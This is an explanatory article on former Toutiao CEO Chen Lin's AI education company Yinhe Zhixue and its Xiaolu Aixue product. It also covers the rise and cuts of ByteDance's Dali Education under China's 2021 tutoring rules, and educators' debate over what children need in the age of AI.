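# Former Toutiao CEO Chen Lin's move into AI education

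## What Chen Lin confirmed in November 2026

On the evening of 9 November 2026, Chen Lin (陈林), a former chief executive of the Chinese news app Toutiao, published a long essay on his personal WeChat account titled "Why do I still want to do education?" (我为什么还要做教育？). In it he publicly acknowledged for the first time that he had left ByteDance, the company behind Toutiao, and started an AI education business. Chinese technology sites covered the essay the next day. TechNode's English-language report, *Former Toutiao CEO Chen Lin confirms AI education venture* (2026), also published on 10 November, describes his product, Xiaolu Aixue (小鹿爱学), as an AI learning platform for schools that gives pupils interactive lessons and practice exercises and lets teachers follow their progress.

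The company behind the product is Beijing Yinhe Zhixue Education Technology (北京银河智学教育科技有限公司), or Yinhe Zhixue for short. A similarly named product, Xiaolu AI Programming (小鹿AI编程), belongs to a different company.

### Chen's career at ByteDance

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance, which operates TikTok and Douyin, in Beijing in 2012. The Information counts it among the world's largest technology firms. ByteDance's Chinese news app, Toutiao (今日头条), uses an algorithm to choose the articles each reader sees.

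Chen joined ByteDance (字节跳动) in its first year. The fullest account of how he got there is a speech he gave to the company's education staff in July 2020, which ByteDance published in full. He grew up in a village in Hunan, where his mother and an uncle were teachers, and graduated from Peking University in 2008. He then worked at Microsoft, Tencent, Yahoo and Alibaba in about three years. In 2011 he and a colleague left to build a social-networking product in an old, poorly heated flat they rented by the south gate of Tsinghua University, and they nearly ran out of money. Zhang approached him in March 2012. Chen agreed to join after one long conversation, brought his co-founder with him and sold the start-up's office equipment to ByteDance. Yinhe Zhixue is therefore the second company he has founded, after more than a decade at ByteDance.

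At ByteDance, Chen was product manager for several of the main products, and in November 2018 he became chief executive of Toutiao. Zhang still held that post in March of that year, when he spoke at Tsinghua in a conversation that 环球网 (Huanqiu) published.

ITBear's *原今日头条CEO陈林离职创业 押注AI教育* (2026), a republished TechWeb report, correctly says that Chen became chief executive of Dali Education (大力教育) in 2020, when ByteDance adopted that name as a separate brand for its education business. But Chen told his staff in July 2020 that he had already dropped all his other work for education in 2019, and that he and Zhang had been discussing the subject since 2016. So he was running the education business for some time before it was called Dali.

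Beijing's regulatory crackdown had derailed ByteDance's expansion into education by mid-2022, according to The Star's *TikTok co-founder quits ByteDance after edtech experiment flop* (2022). Coco Feng of the *South China Morning Post* reported thousands of layoffs at Dali. Chen left frontline management the same year.

### His own account of the years after 2022

What follows rests mostly on Chen's word. He writes that he felt guilty watching colleagues who had worked beside him leave, and that his health failed at almost the same time. *字节前高级副总裁陈林首谈离职，修养后携团队回归AI教育* (2026), from the Phoenix news site 凤凰网, quotes his essay as saying that he "had to step down from the post". It also relays his account that he then stayed in hospital, went through rehabilitation, and settled into a slow routine of reading, walking and meditation, with visits to various places.

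The recovery took two and a half years. During that time, Chen tried investing and advised several ByteDance departments. 杨 (2026), *原今日头条CEO陈林宣布创业，选择AI教育赛道* (a report for the news site DoNews), and other reports describe all of this in much the same words because they all drew on Chen's essay. Their agreement shows that they read the essay correctly, but it does not independently confirm his account.

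The essay perhaps leaves open when Chen left ByteDance. He gave up his management post in 2022 but still did advisory work for the company during his recovery. None of the November reports gives the date he left the company or specifies whether he advised it as an employee on reduced duties or as an outsider. Chen has confirmed that he had left by November 2026.

Before starting the new project, Chen discussed it with Zhang, who had by then stepped down as chairman and chief executive. Zhang asked Chen, who had been ill, whether his health was up to it, according to ITBear's retelling. That question is Zhang's only reported involvement, and nothing in the coverage suggests that he invested or promised to help. Chen traces his decision to choose education again to a rainy night in Xinjiang in June 2023, when he was thinking about ChatGPT and what it would do to the next generation.

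### The company register

Registration records provide an independent check on Chen's account. Yinhe Zhixue was registered in late 2024 and Chen owns 100 percent of it, according to the data that 杨 cites. The date fits the essay, since two and a half years from the first half of 2022 end in the second half of 2024. The media outlet Tech Planet (Tech星球) also places the start of the business in 2024, in a longer follow-up that appeared on the NetEase portal as 网易's *字节元老再战AI教育，陈林能否“大力”出奇迹？* (2026).

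The same follow-up, of 20 November, reported a change of legal representative that the first day's reports had missed. Chen owned the company, but until October 2026 its legal representative, the person who acts in a Chinese company's name, was Wang Zhuo (王卓). Wang Zhuo was Yinhe Zhixue's chief executive and a former vice-president of the education group at iFlytek, the speech-recognition and AI company that leads the market for classroom software. On 14 October, according to the company-data service Tianyancha, Wang Peng (王鹏) replaced Wang Zhuo, who also ceased to be manager, director and head of finance. Tech Planet links this to reports that Wang Zhuo had left the company that month.

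The essay appeared less than four weeks after that change. No source connects the two, and the essay may have been in preparation for much longer, but a company that has just lost its chief executive has a reason to put its founder in front of the public. The register records who stepped down and when, but doesn't give the reasons.

### The reports of 2025 and the denial

Almost everything in the November 2026 announcement, including the company's name, had been published thirteen months earlier. DoNews' *陈林*, the site's list of its own stories about Chen, has an entry for 13 October 2025 headlined, in translation, "ByteDance veteran Chen Lin leaves to found Yinhe Zhixue, serving junior and senior high school students". According to the summary beneath it, Xiaolu Aixue was in 20 to 30 schools and most of the target market was private. The summary also mentions AI that answers pupils' questions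 in class.

凤凰网 reports that people close to ByteDance denied the rumours at the time, but it doesn't name them, date the denial or identify the report they were denying. The other outlets place the rumours in 2025, so the denial was probably a response to the October story or one like it, though this is an inference.

The claim that the anonymous sources denied had two parts: that Chen had left ByteDance, and that he had founded a start-up. The register shows that the start-up had existed for most of a year by October 2025, so if the denial covered that part, it was false, whatever the sources believed. The first part is harder to judge. If Chen still had some formal tie to ByteDance in 2025, perhaps from his advisory work, someone inside the company could have truthfully said that he had not resigned. His essay does not rule this out, because it confirms the departure but, as far as anyone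 has reported, does not date it. The denial deserves little weight either way, because its sources are unnamed and Chen has since contradicted at least part of it.

### A company already at work

Some of the November headlines wrongly described Chen's start-up as still to come. An item from the news site IT Home (IT之家), carried on NetEase (网易) as *原今日头条CEO陈林首次公开承认离职，筹备AI教育创业* (2026), said Chen was "preparing" an AI education start-up, but it also noted that his WeChat profile already introduced him as the founder of Xiaolu Aixue. Chen's essay disclosed a venture that had launched long before.

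The best evidence for this comes from outside the company. A teacher in Henan told Tech Planet that her school had introduced Xiaolu Aixue in the first year of senior high school the year before (2025) and had given every pupil a tablet to use it on. She is one anonymous teacher describing one school, but she had no product to sell, and her date matches the DoNews summary of October 2025.

Promotional material supports this. In September 2026, two months before the essay, 中华网's *智慧课堂供应商怎么比较？* (2026), an advertisement in the form of a buyer's guide, presented Xiaolu Aixue as its model example and described two classes at Xinhua No. 1 High School (新化一中) that were using it for everyday teaching. The advertisement is poor evidence that the product works well, but decent evidence that it was on sale at the time, because companies do not usually pay to recommend something that schools cannot yet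 buy.

The extent of the business's spread is less certain. By November 2026 the company claimed on its website more than 500 schools in 24 of China's provincial-level regions, as 网易 reported in the Tech Planet piece. That would be roughly twentyfold growth in thirteen months from the 20 to 30 schools of October 2025, but the two figures may not count the same thing. The website's figure is a running total of schools the company has "served and cooperated with", which could include a school that ran a short trial and stopped. The earlier figure came from a press summary that does not explain how it was calculated.

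Tech Planet observed that Chen's essay does not mention Xinglu Aixue (星鹿爱学), a second brand through which Yinhe Zhixue's software reaches families and private study rooms. A partner company runs the brand and was recruiting franchisees at the time. A reader who knew the company only from the essay would have an incomplete idea of what it sells and to whom, though an essay about a founder's ideals need not list every sales channel.

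### In what sense it is a ByteDance venture

Chinese business journalists call start-ups founded by former ByteDance employees "ByteDance-lineage" (字节系). Tech Planet applies the term to Chen and also describes Yinhe Zhixue as having ByteDance's "backing" (背书). That word can mean no more than the credibility a founder gains from a famous former employer. Taken literally, it would mean support from the company, but the evidence for that is thin.

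Chen holds all the registered shares in Yinhe Zhixue, so neither ByteDance nor Zhang is a registered shareholder. The company has not disclosed any outside investment either, which is unusual among its peers. By Tech Planet's admittedly incomplete count, 30 of the 30-odd founders to come out of ByteDance in the past two years have raised funds. A share register would not show a loan or a private agreement, so Chen's full ownership does not rule out outside funding. But so far nobody has produced evidence that this is a ByteDance company.

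ByteDance appears to be a supplier. Xiaolu Aixue runs partly on Doubao, ByteDance's family of large language models, under what 千龙网's *AI课堂哪家值得推荐？* (2026), another piece of promotional copy, calls an official licence. Licensing a model from ByteDance does not make Yinhe Zhixue part of ByteDance. ByteDance is also a competitor. Tech Planet lists it with Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and others among the large firms already in the AI education market when Chen arrived.

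The company's main continuity with ByteDance is its people. According to Tech Planet, most of the core team come from ByteDance's education business, Dali, Doubao and a learning product called Hema Aixue (河马爱学). Some of the customers are schools that Chen's teams first won as clients in the Dali years. Such experience and contacts are valuable to a new company, which can use them without approval from ByteDance's shareholders. Not everyone came from ByteDance, however. Wang Zhuo, who ran the company until October, had made his career in education technology at iFlytek.

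Chen took some of Dali Education's staff and school contacts, and his own experience of running it, but not the business itself. 凤凰网 blurs this distinction. Its report opens by saying that Chen returned to entrepreneurship "with Dali Education" (携大力教育), which implies that he took the business out of ByteDance and restarted it. A few paragraphs later, it says he launched the product with former Dali colleagues and new partners. Only the second account fits the other evidence. Dali Education was a ByteDance business with its own brand and products, so ByteDance would have had to sell it or give it to Chen. No outlet has reported such a transfer, and Yinhe Zhixue is a separate company that dates only from late 2024.

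## ByteDance's earlier education business and why it shrank

ByteDance began investing in education start-ups and developing its own products in 2016, according to Sixth Tone's *ByteDance Cuts Staff in Education Business Amid Tightening Rules*. Song reported in *ByteDance debuts new brand to reignite its education business* that the unit already had more than 10,000 employees when it took the name Dali Education in October 2020. Most of those jobs were gone by the summer of 2022. ByteDance was losing money on education and laying off education staff well before China's double reduction policy of July 2021, which cut homework and paid tutoring in school subjects and is usually given as the reason for the decline.

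### The speech of July 2020

Chen told staff his life story and set out his plans for the business in a speech on 16 July 2020 for the education department's first anniversary. He said ByteDance would spend enormous sums in each of the next three years and did not expect a profit even in the third. The published text (ByteDance, 2020) gives no budget, but Ge reported in *ByteDance slashes edtech headcount as regulators curtail private tutoring* that the company had promised 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) a year for five years, starting in 2020.

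Chen justified the spending by pointing to three problems. In society, good teaching was scarce and unevenly spread. He described a photograph of a village child doing homework on muddy ground with a plastic stool for a desk, and said his home village still looked like that. In schools, chores took up most of teachers' energy. His mother had to cut her pupils' test papers into wax stencils by hand, and as a boy he helped her print and mark them. At home, parents had to help with homework without training or proper tools, and Chen joked that he wanted a rolling pin after ten minutes of tutoring his own child.

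Some outsiders thought ByteDance was in education to make money from its apps' huge audiences. Chen replied that if this were the aim, he would start by closing the education department, which was losing money. His reply is a fair answer to the charge that ByteDance wanted quick profits, but a weaker one to the suspicion that it meant to profit from those audiences later, since a company can accept years of losses for that purpose.

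Chen also said that ByteDance's main advantages in education were its resolve and culture, ahead of its traffic and technology. He said other big internet companies would try a small project and drop it when it failed.

### Who taught and who paid

Parents paid for most of what Dali sold. EqualOcean counted more than 20 education projects in June 2021 and described all the key ones as consumer businesses.

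GoGoKid, launched in May 2018, gave children up to the age of 12 one-to-one English lessons online with foreign teachers. Because each teacher taught only one child at a time, teaching costs rose with the number of pupils. Chen acknowledged in his speech that outsiders thought the model too expensive to grow. He said GoGoKid was working on ways to lower the cost of foreign teachers, and that these would overturn the market if they succeeded, but he didn't describe them.

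Guagualong (瓜瓜龙) taught children aged about two to eight through recorded, animated lessons. ByteDance marketed these as AI courses, starting with English in March 2020, and sponsored a hit television variety show to promote them. Showing a recorded lesson to more children adds little cost, but Guagualong still needed many staff. Ge reported nearly 8,000 tutors for more than 200,000 pupils, or about one for every 25. One former employee told Ge that her job was to manage WeChat groups and deal with parents on behalf of the instructors.

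In 2019, ByteDance bought Qingbei Wangxiao (清北网校), where human teachers gave live-streamed classes in school subjects to primary and secondary pupils. *ByteDance's Pivot Towards Education* (Khan and Yang, 2021) gives the price as 20 million yuan. One teacher could teach a large class, so the cost per pupil was potentially far lower than GoGoKid's. But rivals had been selling this kind of tutoring for years, and Khan and Yang considered ByteDance a follower in the market.

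The study hardware had no teacher. Dali's first device, a desk lamp with cameras and a phone-sized screen, could recognise text and pictures in a textbook to help with homework. The basic version cost 799 yuan and one that tracked a child's posture cost 1,099 yuan, according to Song. Parents bought the lamp to monitor their children's work.

Dali also had a school business. Khan and Yang reported that by the end of 2020 it had served more than 3,500 schools, with a combined 5.7 million teachers, pupils and parents. They don't give its revenue or say how many of the schools paid.

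### The double reduction rules

The policy took effect on 24 July 2021 with *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021), a joint order from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. Its strictest provisions cover tutoring in school subjects during compulsory education (years 1 to 9). The table lists its main rules for tutoring companies and the ByteDance products they affected.

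| Matter | Rule | ByteDance product affected |
|---|---|---|
| New companies | Local authorities stop approving companies that tutor school subjects in years 1–9; existing online ones must apply again for permission | Qingbei |
| Profit | Existing subject-tutoring companies must register as non-profits | Qingbei |
| Capital | No stock-market listing; no listed company may use stock-market money to invest in them; no foreign stakes | Qingbei |
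| Teaching days | No subject classes at weekends, on public holidays or in school vacations | Qingbei |
| Online hours | Lessons of 30 minutes at most, ten-minute breaks, finish by 9 p.m. | Qingbei, GoGoKid |
| Foreign teachers | No hiring of foreign teachers who are outside China | GoGoKid |
| Pre-school children | No online teaching | Guagualong |
| Photo search | Online tutoring companies may not offer tools that look up the answer to a photographed question | Possibly the study lamp |
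| Advertising | No tutoring advertisements in mainstream media, on online platforms or in public places | All the tutoring brands |

The English translation of the foreign-teacher rule wrongly presents it as a ban on all foreign staff. The original Chinese text forbids companies from hiring foreigners who live abroad but lets them employ those who live in China, subject to other regulations. The narrower ban was still enough to end a service like GoGoKid, because foreign teachers in China are fewer and cost more, and Chen had planned to make foreign teachers cheaper.

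The limits on teaching time hurt Qingbei even before the profit rule. Tutoring companies do much of their business at weekends and in the holidays, but Qingbei could now teach school subjects only on weekday evenings until nine. Local governments would also set standards for course fees once the companies had become non-profits, according to China Daily's *New guideline set to reduce homework, tutoring burden on students*. ByteDance could then take no profit from the classes Qingbei still sold.

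The rules were looser for other education businesses. Companies could keep tutoring senior high school pupils under existing licences, though authorities were to regulate this tutoring along similar lines and approve no new companies. The policy did not cover adult courses or software that schools buy, which has its own rules.

### The layoffs of 2021 and 2022

In March 2021 ByteDance announced a four-month drive to recruit 10,000 people for its education business. On 7 June Chen told an internal meeting that management was patient and would keep investing. He also promised no layoffs, according to *ByteDance cuts edtech headcount amid private tutoring crackdown* (Ye and Lee, 2021). There were already warnings. In May a central reform committee had called for strict handling of tutoring companies that broke the rules, and several rivals had stopped hiring some new sales staff and tutors.

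The layoffs began less than two weeks after the rules came out. Caixin's *ByteDance Lays Off Hundreds After China's Tutoring Crackdown* (2021), a Bloomberg story, reported that GoGoKid was closing completely while Guagualong and Qingbei turned to subjects such as coding and art. Its source said there were "at least hundreds" of job losses, while Ge reported thousands. Ge's figure is probably closer, because Ye and Lee, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported that Guagualong would dismiss half of its in-house tutors by the end of August. That would be about 4,000 of nearly 8,000 tutors.

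More than 1,000 people were laid off in a second round in November, mostly in tutoring for years 1 to 9, according to TechNode's *ByteDance begins another round of edtech layoffs* (2021). The August cuts had mainly affected sales staff and tutors, but the November cuts also affected product development, research, hardware and the teams that worked with schools. Total headcount had dropped from 15,000 at the start of the year to under 10,000. ByteDance also reorganised that month, putting Dali in charge of vocational learning and the training of ByteDance's own employees, according to TechNode's *ByteDance to reorganize businesses into six new units* (2021).

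Accounts of the final cuts in mid-2022 seem to conflict. TechNode relayed an 18 June China Star Market report that ByteDance would lay off about 3,000 education staff and disband every team except those for adult learners, leaving just under 5,000 people. In July, EqualOcean reported that the education business had cut about 80 percent of its staff and had about 1,000 left.

The figures probably differ because the reports cover different dates. If 1,000 people were left after an 80 percent cut, there had been about 5,000 before it, almost exactly the number expected to remain in the June report. The unit would then have gone from about 8,000 people, which fits the "under 10,000" of the previous November, to 5,000 in June and then to 1,000. The two reports are hard to reconcile as a single round, because losing 3,000 people out of 8,000 is a cut of less than 40 percent. Alternatively, the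 outlets may have counted different units, such as all of ByteDance's education staff in one case and only Dali's in the other, but neither makes that distinction. No source follows the headcount from June to July, so the sequence is an inference.

### Regulation or weak economics?

Most accounts blame regulation. Feng and Zhou wrote in *Zhang Yiming’s education dream dashed by Beijing as ByteDance pulls back* that Beijing's policy change had ended the founder's hopes of a private education empire. According to 凤凰网, Chen's November 2026 essay attributes the contraction to a change in the external environment in 2022. That date is too late, since the rules came out in July 2021 and thousands of people had left by the end of that year.

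The timing strongly supports this explanation for the tutoring products. ByteDance was still hiring in the spring of 2021 but had started laying people off by early August. It first cut the products that the new rules made illegal or nearly so. An intern in the education unit told Sixth Tone that everyone in the office saw what was coming as soon as the policy was announced. Rivals with quite different histories, including TAL and Gaotu, stopped within months offering tutoring for years 1 to 9.

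But GoGoKid had already run into trouble two years earlier. ByteDance had reportedly spent more than 400 million yuan on it by January 2019, according to TechNode, and cut half of GoGoKid's staff that April. (Song gives 70 percent, which may be a mix-up with rumours, relayed by TechNode (2019), that ByteDance was cutting the sales team by 70 percent.) An anonymous employee blamed the high cost of doing business and the difficulty of finding customers. Regulation was also a factor. In August 2018 the government had barred tutoring companies from charging for more than three months at a time, so GoGoKid could no longer sell the year-long courses that had brought in much of the industry's cash.

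The rest of the industry was also losing money. Caixin's *Online Learning Specialists Burning Cash as Fast as They Can Raise It* (2021), published six months before the crackdown, reported that fewer than a third of pupils stayed with an online provider for more than a year, so companies had to keep paying to attract new customers. In the third quarter of 2020, GSX Techedu, later renamed Gaotu, spent 2.06 billion yuan on marketing, more than its revenue of 1.99 billion, and lost 933 million.

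It is hard to tell how much of this applied to ByteDance, because it published no separate results for education. Caixin's *TikTok Owner ByteDance’s 2020 Revenue More Than Doubles* (2021) reports that the whole company made an operating loss of 14.7 billion yuan in 2020. If it spent the promised 10 billion on education that year, the unit could account for a large part of that loss, but nobody has reported how much it actually spent.

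Dali's losses also don't show that the business had failed. Chen had said there would be no profit for three years, and the rules arrived after one, so we can't know whether Dali would have become profitable by 2023 or kept losing money indefinitely. The rules deepened losses at Gaotu, which was already losing money. Its net loss for 2021 was 3.1 billion yuan, well over double the previous year's, according to Jiemian's *Gaotu loses 3.1 billion after transformation*.

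The best evidence that ByteDance's education business was weak before the rules concerns its management. Xiao, in *Big data worked miracles for ByteDance. Now it has become a curse*, described a unit that hired and fired in waves and set its teams targets for users and revenue every two months. Guagualong and Qingbei each went through several heads who missed their targets. Xiao concluded that ByteDance had not beaten any competitor in education by the time the crackdown came. The article dates from 2022, when the outcome was known, and relies on former employees, who may have had grievances. But Khan and Yang had already judged most of the consumer products a failure in May 2021, before the rules. The two-month targets are also hard to reconcile with the patience that Chen had called ByteDance's great advantage.

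Regulation is enough to explain why GoGoKid and tutoring for young children ended, whatever their prospects had been, but it explains much less about the products that remained legal. According to EqualOcean, at least half of the hardware team was to be cut in 2022, even though parents could still buy a study lamp. The lamp had ordinary commercial problems: its maker had to pay for production before selling anything, needed content to suit different regions and schools, and had few physical shops to sell through. EqualOcean also thought that ByteDance was cutting costs because it wanted to go public.

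Regulation alone is a less convincing explanation for the cuts to the school business. In June 2021 Chen had promised to invest heavily in products for schools, but in November ByteDance was laying off staff who worked with schools. With parents' fees gone, the company may have had less reason to pay for the rest of the unit. But Xiao, citing LatePost, also reports a problem unrelated to the rules. The team behind Aixue, a product that used AI to generate problem sets for individual pupils, was reviewed every two months and never had time to sign up enough schools for a proper trial before the next review.

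## The essay's argument for working on education

Chen wanted to work in education long before ChatGPT existed. In his July 2020 speech, which ByteDance published, he said the education business's mission was to innovate in education and help every person succeed (创新教育，成就每一个人). In his November 2026 essay, he keeps much the same aim but adds a newer reason for it, which is that AI has changed what children need.

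Chen did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument. Pieced together from the Chinese coverage, it runs like this:

1. AI is gradually taking over professional skills in every trade.
2. Children therefore need more than those skills.
3. What they need is exercise, knowledge, experience and inner strength (运动、知识、阅历、心力).
4. AI can make learning knowledge more efficient, but what really moves a person happens between people.
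5. Many people are already making AI stronger, so Chen wants to help people become better.

Chen traces the first step of his argument to a rainy night in June 2023 at Sayram Lake (赛里木湖) in Xinjiang. 杨 and IT Home report that he began to worry deeply about how the next generation would grow up. The later steps come at the end of the essay, which 凤凰网 quotes. Chen adds there that even if AI one day surpasses human beings, the most important thing for a person is still to live as himself.

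That last remark complicates the argument. The argument depends almost entirely on its first step if Chen is worried about how children will earn a living, but hardly at all if he wants them to live as themselves, since they would need exercise and inner strength for that even without chatbots. He seems to hold both views, and they are compatible. Parents have long justified a childhood spent on test papers by the job it leads to, and that justification weakens if machines can do the job.

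### The four terms

None of the November reports quotes a definition of the four terms, so the meanings given here are based on ordinary Chinese usage and Chen's other remarks. 运动 is sport or physical exercise. 知识 is knowledge, here evidently the kind taught in schools, since Chen thinks AI can help with this part. 阅历 is what a person has seen and lived through. It suggests a range of places, people and setbacks, unlike 经验, the practical know-how someone can gain by doing one job for years.

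心力 is the hardest to translate. The first character covers both heart and mind, and the second means strength. In its older sense, the word means the mental and physical effort a person puts into something, as in the set phrase 心力交瘁, "worn out in mind and body." Chinese entrepreneurs also use it for the reserve this effort draws on, the stamina to keep doing something hard while it is going badly. "Inner strength" is close, but it doesn't convey that the supply can run out. "Willpower" is too narrow because it suggests forcing oneself.

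Chen best indicates what he means by 心力 when he writes about his recovery. He says the worst tiredness is tiredness of the heart (心累), and that everything else is bearable without it. He also considers it lucky to find something one truly wants to do and have the chance to do it. Judging by these remarks, 心力 is probably what protects a person from 心累, and it comes largely from having a purpose of one's own.

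The list also resembles how Chen spent his recovery from illness, when he walked, read, visited various places and meditated. He may have based it partly on what helped him get better. That would make it sincere, but one adult's recovery is weak evidence of what children need.

People who work in schools offer better evidence. Ren Xipeng (任希鹏), who teaches at a high-scoring senior high school, spoke at a seminar on education in the age of AI held by the magazine 文化纵横. In July, the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu (虎嗅) republished three of the talks as *比36岁被AI优化更扎心的，是6岁就被“AI教育”优化了* (2026). That was almost four months before Chen's essay, so none of the speakers was answering him.

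Ren had also been a volunteer teacher in Liangshan, a poor mountain district in Sichuan. He found that his comfortable middle-class pupils were more prone to psychological crises than the children there. He argued that a poor child who studies to improve the family's life has a reason to study, while many of his own pupils studied only to prove themselves through marks, and the best of them were often the most anxious. He asks each new class whether three years of senior high school would still mean anything to them if Peking University had already guaranteed them a place. This is a teacher's impression, and schools in poor areas may simply notice fewer crises. Still, the lack of a reason to study that he describes is very close to a lack of 心力.

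Zhu Peng (朱鹏), the head of a school in Tianjin, gives figures on exercise in his talk *下课了不能疯跑？* (2026). His pupils have a PE lesson every day and two long breaks, of 40 and 35 minutes. They averaged 83.3 in a 2024 fitness test, against 71.3 nationally, and the school has had the best senior high entrance results of any public school in its district for four years running. These are the school's own claims, and its reputation can attract strong pupils, so the exercise may not have caused the results. But the case suggests that a school can give up a good deal of desk time without its marks falling sharply.

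Xie Kang (谢康), who once ran business analytics at Dell and has spent 12 years on education projects, has a similar list. In *AI时代的教育，要让人真正拥有感受幸福的能力* (2026), he told the demographer Qiao Xiaochun (乔晓春) that schools should build resilience, cooperation and the capacity to feel happy. He thinks children should face setbacks they can bear, with support from adults. This is at least a method for developing something like 心力, whereas the coverage of Chen's essay doesn't report any method.

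### Professional skills and AI

Chen's 2023 worry has held up well as far as AI's abilities are concerned. Jiang Yifan (蒋一凡) interviewed more than thirty students, teachers and AI workers for *模型一代* (2026), an article on how AI is changing Chinese universities. Jiang notes that an AI took less than four days to prove a special case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had troubled mathematicians for nearly a century. One student used AI to produce four acceptable papers in a week. These are hard kinds of desk work, so difficulty alone no longer protects a profession. But the evidence doesn't cover jobs such as nursing or plumbing, so it doesn't support a claim about "every trade".

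Whether people lose their work when AI acquires their skills is a separate question. For now, some skills have become far more valuable. AI companies pay interns up to 3,000 yuan a day. Jiang, who studied humanities, would have considered that an ideal monthly wage for an internship. Four of the five people in one Peking University doctoral group went to companies that build large models.

Language teaching is a more typical case, because AI affected it early. Min Xuefei (闵雪飞), who teaches Portuguese at Peking University, told the seminar that most of her latest graduates had gone straight into jobs, mainly with Chinese companies expanding abroad. She thinks language is only the base and that the ability to deal with people from another culture matters more. She also expects AI to take the jobs that would have suited her shyer students, if it has not already. Her graduates come from one of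 China's two most prestigious universities, so they are not average. But their experience supports Chen's second step better than the salaries at AI companies do, because employers still want them for their other abilities even though the skill they studied is now easy to get.

### What exams and employers reward

Schools have much less reason than Chen to look beyond the old skills. Ren's school prides itself on a broad education, yet its staff have a saying that Tsinghua and Peking universities are its lifeline. The university entrance exam shapes all three years of study. Officials no longer let schools publicise their top scorers, so schools boast about their "shielded" pupils (屏蔽生), whose marks are so high that the authorities hide them. Ren says the exit outweighs everything, because people judge a school by where its pupils go next, and good results bring in stronger pupils the following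 year.

AI has so far strengthened closed-book exams in universities as well. Many of Min's colleagues have replaced the final paper with a written test because they can't tell who wrote the paper, and Jiang found teachers returning to closed-book tests and face-to-face checks. Students who can work without a machine therefore have an advantage in exams, even if nobody will ask them to do so at work. Min would prefer oral exams, which test how a student thinks and speaks. These would bring assessment closer to Chen's ideas, but she did not describe a trend toward them.

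Employers have gone further in asking for what Chen calls 阅历, though only a narrow sort. According to Min, large companies now expect three or four internships. Each can take at least three days a week, eight to ten hours a day, for three months, and the hours count towards a permanent job. Min objects that companies are shifting the training of junior staff onto universities, and that internships now do more harm to her teaching than AI does. She sends nearly all her students abroad for a term so that they have to arrange their own lives, and says they come back less afraid of looking for work. Their internships begin the summer after they return.

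Chen may be right about what today's pupils will need at thirty, but a pupil who starts senior high school this year still has to sit the entrance exam in three years. A family that gives up practice papers for travel or sport takes a risk while everyone else keeps competing. Ren doubts that abolishing the exam would help, because he thinks society would find another way to rank people. Xie is more hopeful. He argues that AI gives everyone the same access to knowledge, so marks are no longer the main advantage. Ren's account of how schools, parents and universities behave makes Xie's view hard to accept for now. The exam and the competition around it make it much harder for a school to act on Chen's claim about what children need.

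### Learning from AI and from people

Min's teaching gives some support to the first half of Chen's fourth step, that AI makes learning more efficient. She now gives second-year students difficult intellectual history texts about north-eastern Brazil, with AI to explain the hard passages. She says this was almost impossible at that stage before AI. Some students became interested enough in Brazil's land and politics to plan fieldwork there.

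But the same teacher raises the most awkward objection to it. Teachers used to concentrate on helping average students improve and the weakest keep up. She says AI lets good students achieve more but lets the rest fall further behind, because they can have it do everything for them. In its introduction to the talks, the magazine 文化纵横 describes the second group as students who lack self-discipline. Jiang adds that paid models may widen the gap further, since some students can afford better ones.

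Min was talking about university students with unrestricted access to AI, but school software can block some shortcuts. In the Henan school that Tech Planet described, the pupils' tablets run only Xiaolu Aixue, so pupils can't use them to get another chatbot to write an essay. But a locked tablet can't make a bored pupil think, and a keen pupil may still gain more from the same lesson. Trials of AI tutors are better evidence of the size of that difference than a seminar is.

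The second half of the step, that what moves people happens between people, is partly a factual claim and partly a value judgment. In *乡村教师与AI* (2026), Liu Zijian (刘自艰) reports on a primary school in rural Zhejiang with 67 pupils, most of whom live apart from parents who work elsewhere. The school's AI programs give only praise, miss details of how a child forms the strokes of a character, and ignore differences in temperament. Teachers there said no device could supply a smile or applause in the moment. Yet the children were willing to speak English aloud to a virtual character, and a shy child may find that easier than speaking to a person.

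Min worries that virtual companions, which can offer emotional comfort, are so agreeable that real people may come to seem too much trouble. She wonders whether students will still be able to fall in love with a living person. If she is right, Chen's prediction is wrong because AI can move people, but the claim becomes a stronger reason to protect the time children spend with each other.

The seminar's criticism of AI lessons follows from the same concern. Ren likened most talk of AI in schools to the emperor's new clothes, saying it remains a performance as long as the closed-book exam decides everything. Zhou Wenjie (周文杰), another schoolteacher, objected to using AI in place of the teacher. He compared pupils who watch videos on a learning device in class to people who buy a concert ticket and then watch the livestream on their phones. He wants pupils who understand a topic to teach those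 who don't, with AI supporting the exchange.

Ren's point is weaker against Chen's product than it first appears. If only the exam matters, software that raised exam marks would not be just for show, and schools would have good reason to use it. But they would be buying it to raise marks, a purpose that Chen's essay treats as too narrow.

Chen Xiangdong (陈向东), chief executive of the tutoring company Gaotu, had already made a similar case for the human side of education. In *高途CEO陈向东：AI再强也改变不了教育本质* (2026), a post Gaotu published for its twelfth anniversary, he says that AI once made him extremely anxious, but that he decided it was only a tool after touring Silicon Valley and talking to experts. He splits the Chinese word for education, 教育, into teaching (教) and nurturing (育), and argues that education with human warmth will be the hardest for technology to replace.

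Chen Xiangdong and Chen Lin agree on the fourth step and differ on the second. Chen Xiangdong is reassured that the essence of education stays the same, whereas Chen Lin thinks AI has changed what children must get from it. In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds, since a headmaster a century ago could have endorsed exercise, knowledge, experience and inner strength. Each position also suits the man's business, as Gaotu sells live classes with human tutors and Yinhe Zhixue sells software to schools that already have teachers. Praising nurturing is also easy, and Ren's school likewise says that it raises people and not marks.

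### Why build software for the knowledge part?

Starting a company that works on knowledge is odd if the human part of education matters most. An obvious commercial explanation is that knowledge is much easier to sell, because a school can compare marks before and after it buys a product but has no accepted way to measure 心力.

Chen's best reply is that the software frees teachers' time. In 2020 he complained that teachers were stuck in repetitive, mechanical work, and 凤凰网 describes Xiaolu Aixue as a way to lighten their daily load and help pupils fill gaps in their knowledge. If a program takes over routine explanation and practice, teachers can spend more time with the children, so on this view Chen's work on teaching knowledge also supports the other parts of education.

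That requires the software to save teachers more time than it takes up, and the evidence is mixed. Some teachers told Tech Planet that it reduced their work. Others called it a "chicken rib" (鸡肋), something of little use that one hesitates to throw away. They said that in classes with a settled routine, AI explanations and practice brought no obvious relief and gave them another system to learn. The Henan teacher found it only average, and arts teachers may benefit less than others. Her school also requires eight sessions and 60 questions a month on the tablets, a quota that measures how much the product is used, not whether it saves time.

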